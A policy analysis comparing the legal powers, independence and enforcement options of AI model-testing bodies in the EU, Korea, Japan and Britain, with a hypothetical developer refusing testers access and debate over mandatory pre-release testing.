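If testers find that a popular model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the responsible politician may prefer to say nothing, perhaps because the developer is about to build a large data centre in the country or because the developer's home government is threatening tariffs.

In the EU, the responsible commissioner could probably delay the matter for a long time. EU treaties protect the Commission from outside pressure by forbidding commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but they do not protect the AI Office from the Commission. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it sets no equivalent rule for the Office. It also does not require the Commission to publish or act on an evaluation of a general-purpose model.

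Several safeguards would still make a finding harder to suppress in the EU than in Korea or Japan. The scientific panel could send a formal alert if its members learned of the danger, although the Commission does not have to act on it. Once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it needs a decision to close them without a fine. If a complaint from a company that builds on the model started the case, the Commission must hear that company's views first. Members of the European Parliament can also ask questions. But most of these safeguards work only if someone outside the Office already knows there is something to ask about.

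In Korea, the science minister could keep a finding quiet without breaking the AI Basic Act. The Act does not oblige KAISI to publish or the ministry to investigate, and KAISI kept most of its early results private. ETRI's tradition of scientific publication might make that harder, and so might journalists or members of parliament.

The Japanese law offers no more protection, since it does not mention J-AISI. The institute's awkward structure may help a little, because J-AISI reports its results to a council of many ministries. A health or defence official who heard about the model might object if METI stayed silent. But when a dozen ministries share responsibility, each can assume another will deal with the problem.

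British ministers could shelve a finding just as easily, so the claim that a statute secures a tester's independence is weak, at least for these statutes. They give the testers tasks, and in the EU strong powers over companies, but contain little about the testers' relationship with the politicians who oversee them.

A law can protect a body's independence better than this. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, has complete legal discretion over how it does its work and must publish its forecasts. The finance minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. Ministers often dislike the forecasts but cannot block their publication. A similar law for an AI tester would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, and the minister alone should not decide what that exception covers.

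The main objection to making a testing body independent is that it may be ignored. J-AISI's status report argues that being part of a government agency lets the institute promote safety policy directly. The same is true in Brussels, where the people who test a model work in the same institution as those who can restrict it, so they do not have to persuade a separate regulator that the danger is real.

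Data protection law gives this objection some support. The EU made national data protection authorities independent, but Christoph notes that critics say some of them enforce the law inconsistently and have too few resources. By contrast, the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining powers over the largest online platforms. In Britain, too, a research institute more distant from government might not have had a minister willing to lobby for the return of its access to American models.

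Closeness to government helps mainly with findings the government wants to act on, and makes it easier to stay silent about the rest. A country could keep much of the benefit by letting testers publish a summary on their own authority while ministers or commissioners decide how to respond. Japan has started work on the government's response. Its Cabinet Office promises in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) to create mechanisms that feed J-AISI's evaluation results into ministries' rules, guidelines and operations. That should make it harder for officials to ignore results they receive, though it would not let J-AISI share them with anyone else.

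## One refusal under three laws and the case for and against compulsion

A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion sells the same model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, in the EU, Korea and Japan. Officials in all three places can query the model as any customer can, but the developer refuses to give them anything more, such as the weights or a version without safeguards. In the EU, the refusal could lead to fines of up to €600 million. In Korea it could lead indirectly to a fine of about $20,000, and in Japan it would lead to no fine.

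| | EU | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The national government, with technical advice from J-AISI |
| Is the refusal a breach? | Yes, once the Commission has formally required access | No | Arguably, under the general duty to cooperate |
| Steps | Decision requiring access, preliminary findings, the developer's reply, fine | Investigation of the developer's risk management, order to correct a breach, fine for ignoring the order | Request, then guidance or advice |
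| How soon | A few months at best | Generally not before late January 2027 | At once, but with no deadline for an answer |
| Largest fine | €600 million | 30 million won | None |

### How each government could respond

The developer used 20 times the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission could therefore open a risk investigation without first asking for documents. It would consult the AI Board and then adopt a decision stating what access the developer had to give and by when. If the developer still refused, the Commission would send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine.

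The Commission is not required to act quickly. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later, partly because X had not given researchers access to public data. A refusal to give testers access to a model should be easier to prove, since the developer can hardly deny it. But the developer could still argue that the Commission had asked for more access than was "appropriate".

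This developer might pay a fine of €600 million, about eleven days' turnover, if it feared what the testers would find. The Commission could then start a new case or restrict the model's sale. A full ban would cost the developer €4 billion a year if it earns a fifth of its turnover from selling the model in the EU. The Commission would have to show that a ban was necessary, which is hard to do for a model it has not been able to test properly. It might have to rely on ordinary queries or on results from testers abroad.

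In Korea the developer can refuse to let anyone test its model. Its only duties are to manage the risks itself and report to the ministry, and these apply only if the ministry decides that the model meets all three conditions for Article 32. If the ministry suspected that the developer had neglected these duties, it could investigate, order a better assessment and fine the developer if it ignored the order.

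The developer takes in 30 million won about every 30 seconds. It would probably obey the order anyway, because writing a longer risk assessment is less trouble than a public quarrel with the ministry. But the developer would still be assessing itself, and KAISI would have no more access to the model than before.

Japanese officials could ask for access immediately and as often as they liked. If the developer kept refusing, they could issue guidance and make the refusal public. The penalties the government proposed in November would cover a refusal to answer official questions, but not a refusal to allow testing.

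### A smaller developer, and a model kept in-house

If the developer's turnover were €100 million, 3 percent would be €3 million, so the EU's fixed maximum of €15 million would apply. That is 15 percent of turnover, five times the share that the larger developer risks. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and might well choose a lower figure.

Turnover is also a poor guide to what such a company can afford. Training the model would take about 56 million chip-hours, with each chip performing 10^15 operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost some $110 million, or roughly a year's turnover. Only a company with wealthy investors could pay for it, and €15 million might not worry them much, though losing access to EU customers probably would.

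The Korean maximum would stay the same, but the ministry might find a small foreign developer harder to reach. A company of this size falls below the revenue threshold for appointing a representative in Korea, so it would need one only if it met another test, such as a million Korean users a day. Nothing would change in Japan.

If the larger developer keeps the model for its own staff, officials cannot even send it ordinary queries, so a refusal leaves them with nothing to test. The EU's maximum fine would nominally still be €600 million, but the developer would argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it has never placed on the market, and the Court of Justice might agree.

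Korea's Act applies to conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and a model used only inside a Californian office has little effect on either. Japanese officials can ask about AI anywhere, but the developer could refuse with as little consequence as before.

Someone harmed by an escaped in-house model might also have trouble winning in court. Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher who calls the AI Act product legislation, told Soares that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. A court would have to decide whether it was enough that the developer didn't want the model to escape, or whether to examine what the developer had done to prevent it.

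### Why testers might need legal powers

A company that has agreed to testing can later withdraw. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or disclosure of incidents. British ministers accept part of this argument. In a statement to parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology.

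But the same statement is evidence for the voluntary system. According to the statement, several weeks of talks with the companies and the US government kept UK AISI's access in place, and the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An EU case would probably have taken longer than those talks, since a company gets at least 21 days just to answer the preliminary findings. A legal power is therefore a slow way to recover access and is more useful for discouraging companies from refusing it.

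Testers who depend on permission may also have to negotiate what they can say. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, but a company could use the same control to hide an embarrassing result. A right of access would strengthen the tester's position in that negotiation but would not guarantee publication.

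A law can also treat every developer alike. Under a voluntary system, a company that gives testers three weeks with its model accepts the delay and risks bad publicity, while a rival that refuses avoids both. Gori told Soares that competition strongly pressures companies to move quickly. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, wants clearer rules with fines large enough to discourage irresponsible behaviour.

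Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, made a similar case at the Doha Forum in December. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she wants it to become an established requirement that developers give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

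Aviation and drug rules go further than any of the three AI laws, because a regulator must approve a new type of airliner or a new drug before it goes into ordinary use. But drug companies run most of the trials themselves, and the regulator reviews the results. The comparison therefore gives good support for a duty to prove safety before release, but weaker support for testing by a government office. It is also easier to define what a drug trial must show, because a patient takes a known dose for a known illness, while a general-purpose model can do thousands of things, many of which its developer never considered.

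Equal treatment also has limits, because the same rule could be much harder on a small developer, as the 15 percent fine suggests. The Commission already treats companies differently, since it promises more trust to those that have signed the Code of Practice. That seems sensible, provided the Commission still checks the signatories.

Finally, an office with legal powers can act on what it finds. The committee points out that nothing in the British system guarantees action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. UK AISI can tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but the developer can launch the model without fixing them.

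Companies have often acted on the institute's advice. Ticong reports that its findings led Anthropic to change its defences, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. But companies are usually glad to fix vulnerabilities because they want their products to be secure. Whether a developer would cancel a launch worth billions on testers' advice is much less clear, and that is when a government would most want the power to compel it.

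### What testers could lose

An office that can punish a company may learn less from it. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and configurations it did not offer to the public. According to Ticong, the researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. No British law required Anthropic to share any of this. A company would have more reason to hold back a half-finished safeguard if the tester could later use the safeguard's flaws as evidence of negligence.

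The Commission can demand every level of access that a company's own staff have and can fine the company for a misleading answer, so it could argue that it doesn't need the company's trust. But these powers help only with material the Commission knows to ask about. An engineer who trusts a tester may mention a strange result that appears in no document. A company that volunteers information can still choose what to share, though, and the tester may never learn what it left out. There is no good evidence yet on whether testers miss more under compulsion or under voluntary cooperation, because the Commission is not publicly known to have used its power to evaluate a model.

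Legal powers also tend to put lawyers between the engineers on each side. When a wrong answer could cost €600 million, a sensible company will have its lawyers read every answer before sending it. Simple technical questions, such as why a test keeps crashing, then take longer to settle.

The EU's experience with online platforms suggests that a regulator can enforce rules and still have useful discussions with companies. Christoph writes that the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, and that none of the early cases ended in a fine during the first year. He argues that platforms nevertheless took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information, publishing preliminary findings and discussing specific failures with companies. This is mostly an informed impression, since he gives no example of a platform that changed its behaviour for this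 reason.

A law can also apply too late. The EU Act depends largely on when a company places a model on the market, and both the EU and Korea use computing thresholds that may soon be out of date. A voluntary agreement can start at any time. In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, which is earlier than any of the three laws clearly allows officials to test them. But it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*), so it could easily narrow the offer later.

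Parliaments can write laws that apply earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of their own models. Legislators can also leave thresholds to regulations, which ministers can change more quickly than a statute. Even so, officials will always be revising rules for existing models, while a voluntary agreement can cover the next one.

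The most practical objection is that a legal power achieves little without staff who can use it. If the imaginary developer handed over its weights, the EU's evaluation unit of 36 people would have to run the model securely, design tests for it and defend the results against a company with thousands of engineers. Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, about 25,000 times UK AISI's annual funding of £80 million. Computer Weekly reported that Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons technology committee in 2024, had already warned that British regulators were short of money compared with the major developers.

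After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, a congressional inquiry found that the American aviation regulator had delegated too much of its safety work to Boeing. The regulator had the legal power to keep the aircraft on the ground, but it relied on Boeing's staff, partly because they knew the aircraft better. AI regulators face a similar risk because developers know their own systems better than regulators do.

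This argument supports hiring testers but doesn't show that they would be better off without powers. Some powers also need few staff, such as the power to send a company a list of questions. A law could also help pay for expertise by letting the testing body charge companies fees for assessing their products, as medicines regulators do, though the legislature would have to make sure that the body did not come to depend on the goodwill of its largest payers.

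Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, told the BBC the day after Metreweli's speech that legislating alone could cut Britain off from technology developed abroad, including the tools it needs to defend itself. He also argued that a domestic law could do little to restrain frontier development, which is concentrated in the United States and China.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. The EU figure is higher, as Reynolds would expect, but the difference is small. Britain has no AI statute, so something else must explain its 7 percent, and the EU's strict laws on data protection and online platforms could account for some of its 11 percent.

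Reynolds's argument is stronger for Britain than for the EU, because a developer would give up much less revenue by leaving the smaller market. But it is weaker against a modest duty, because a developer that already gives UK AISI early access would lose little if the law required it to continue, and would be unlikely to leave Britain for that reason alone.

### Separating the tester from the enforcer

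One way to keep engineers talking to testers is to have one body test models and another punish companies. Korea has part of this arrangement, since KAISI does research and the ministry enforces the law. But KAISI has no right of access for the ministry to enforce, so the separation helps it little. For the arrangement to work, the law would have to require developers to give the tester access, and the enforcer would have to penalise those that refused.

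One of two useful examples from American aviation is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It can demand evidence but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It sends recommendations to the regulator, which must respond but need not adopt them. An AI institute designed this way would have a legal right to see an AI model but no power to stop the company from selling it.

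The other model is a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and others who make or witness mistakes. The aviation regulator set it up in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later because it thought people would be franker with an agency that could not punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

That exception deals with the hardest question about separation, which is what the tester should tell the enforcer. Companies would treat UK AISI as part of the enforcer if it passed on everything, but if it passed on nothing, it might have to keep quiet about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A law could set a threshold in advance, so that the tester reported serious dangers to the enforcer and ordinary flaws only to the company. Developers would argue over the threshold, but they would know it before they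 shared anything.

Separating testing from enforcement would slow the response. The enforcer would need enough technical knowledge to understand a warning, and a company might use any disagreement between the two bodies to delay. The Commission does both jobs itself, which is a considerable advantage when a danger could spread within days.

### British proposals for a statutory institute

According to SCL, when the British government promised to put its institute on a statutory footing, it also agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

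ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make UK AISI an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for the most capable models. The regulator would have both skilled testers and legal powers from the first day, but the change would put the institute's good relations with developers at risk. The plan would also keep the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers would need to give it further protection before it was independent of them.

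*Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers a new oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain. A separate body might let UK AISI remain a tester that companies are willing to talk to. But it would need its own specialists, and existing institutes hardly have enough.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes roughly the middle course. It wants statutory powers for access and a power to stop a release, but it also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made the institute's work possible. It says the government, which answers to parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, so the institute would supply evidence for ministers' decisions.

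Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair in a letter of 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing a recurrence, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

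Smith, who opposes the amendment, considers it far more sweeping. She says it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. She also objects that the government introduced the clause so late that parliament would have little chance to examine it.

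The two descriptions are compatible, since a clause with a modest purpose can be broadly worded. If Smith is right about the wording, Britain could gain the power to test models through a law about essential services, without passing an AI act. But the power would depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write, and it would suit a model that runs a power station better than one still in a developer's laboratory. It is also in tension with Reynolds's position in December that Britain should seek international agreement before requiring independent testing.

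### The September call for mandatory testing

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of the most advanced models. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among them. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not. A version Finland published the day before lists 20 countries and does not include Korea.

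The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls on companies to include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" in their safety protocols and says that qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks. The governments making the call do not promise to pass laws that would require such testing. For themselves, they propose common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

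The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, thus signed a call that goes beyond the EU's own law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, but not to let an independent evaluator test them before release. For most of the other signatories, the call is a statement of intent, because they have few leading developers of their own and the text sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

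Their agreement could still matter if it led to a shared standard. A developer is more likely to accept one demanding test that 20 governments recognise than 20 different ones, and would find it harder to threaten to leave all 20 markets at once. A shared standard is also the best answer to Reynolds, who warned about Britain acting alone.

On 9 November, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. Britain hopes to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and the government's proposals include a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He has not ruled out introducing protections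 at home before those negotiations end.
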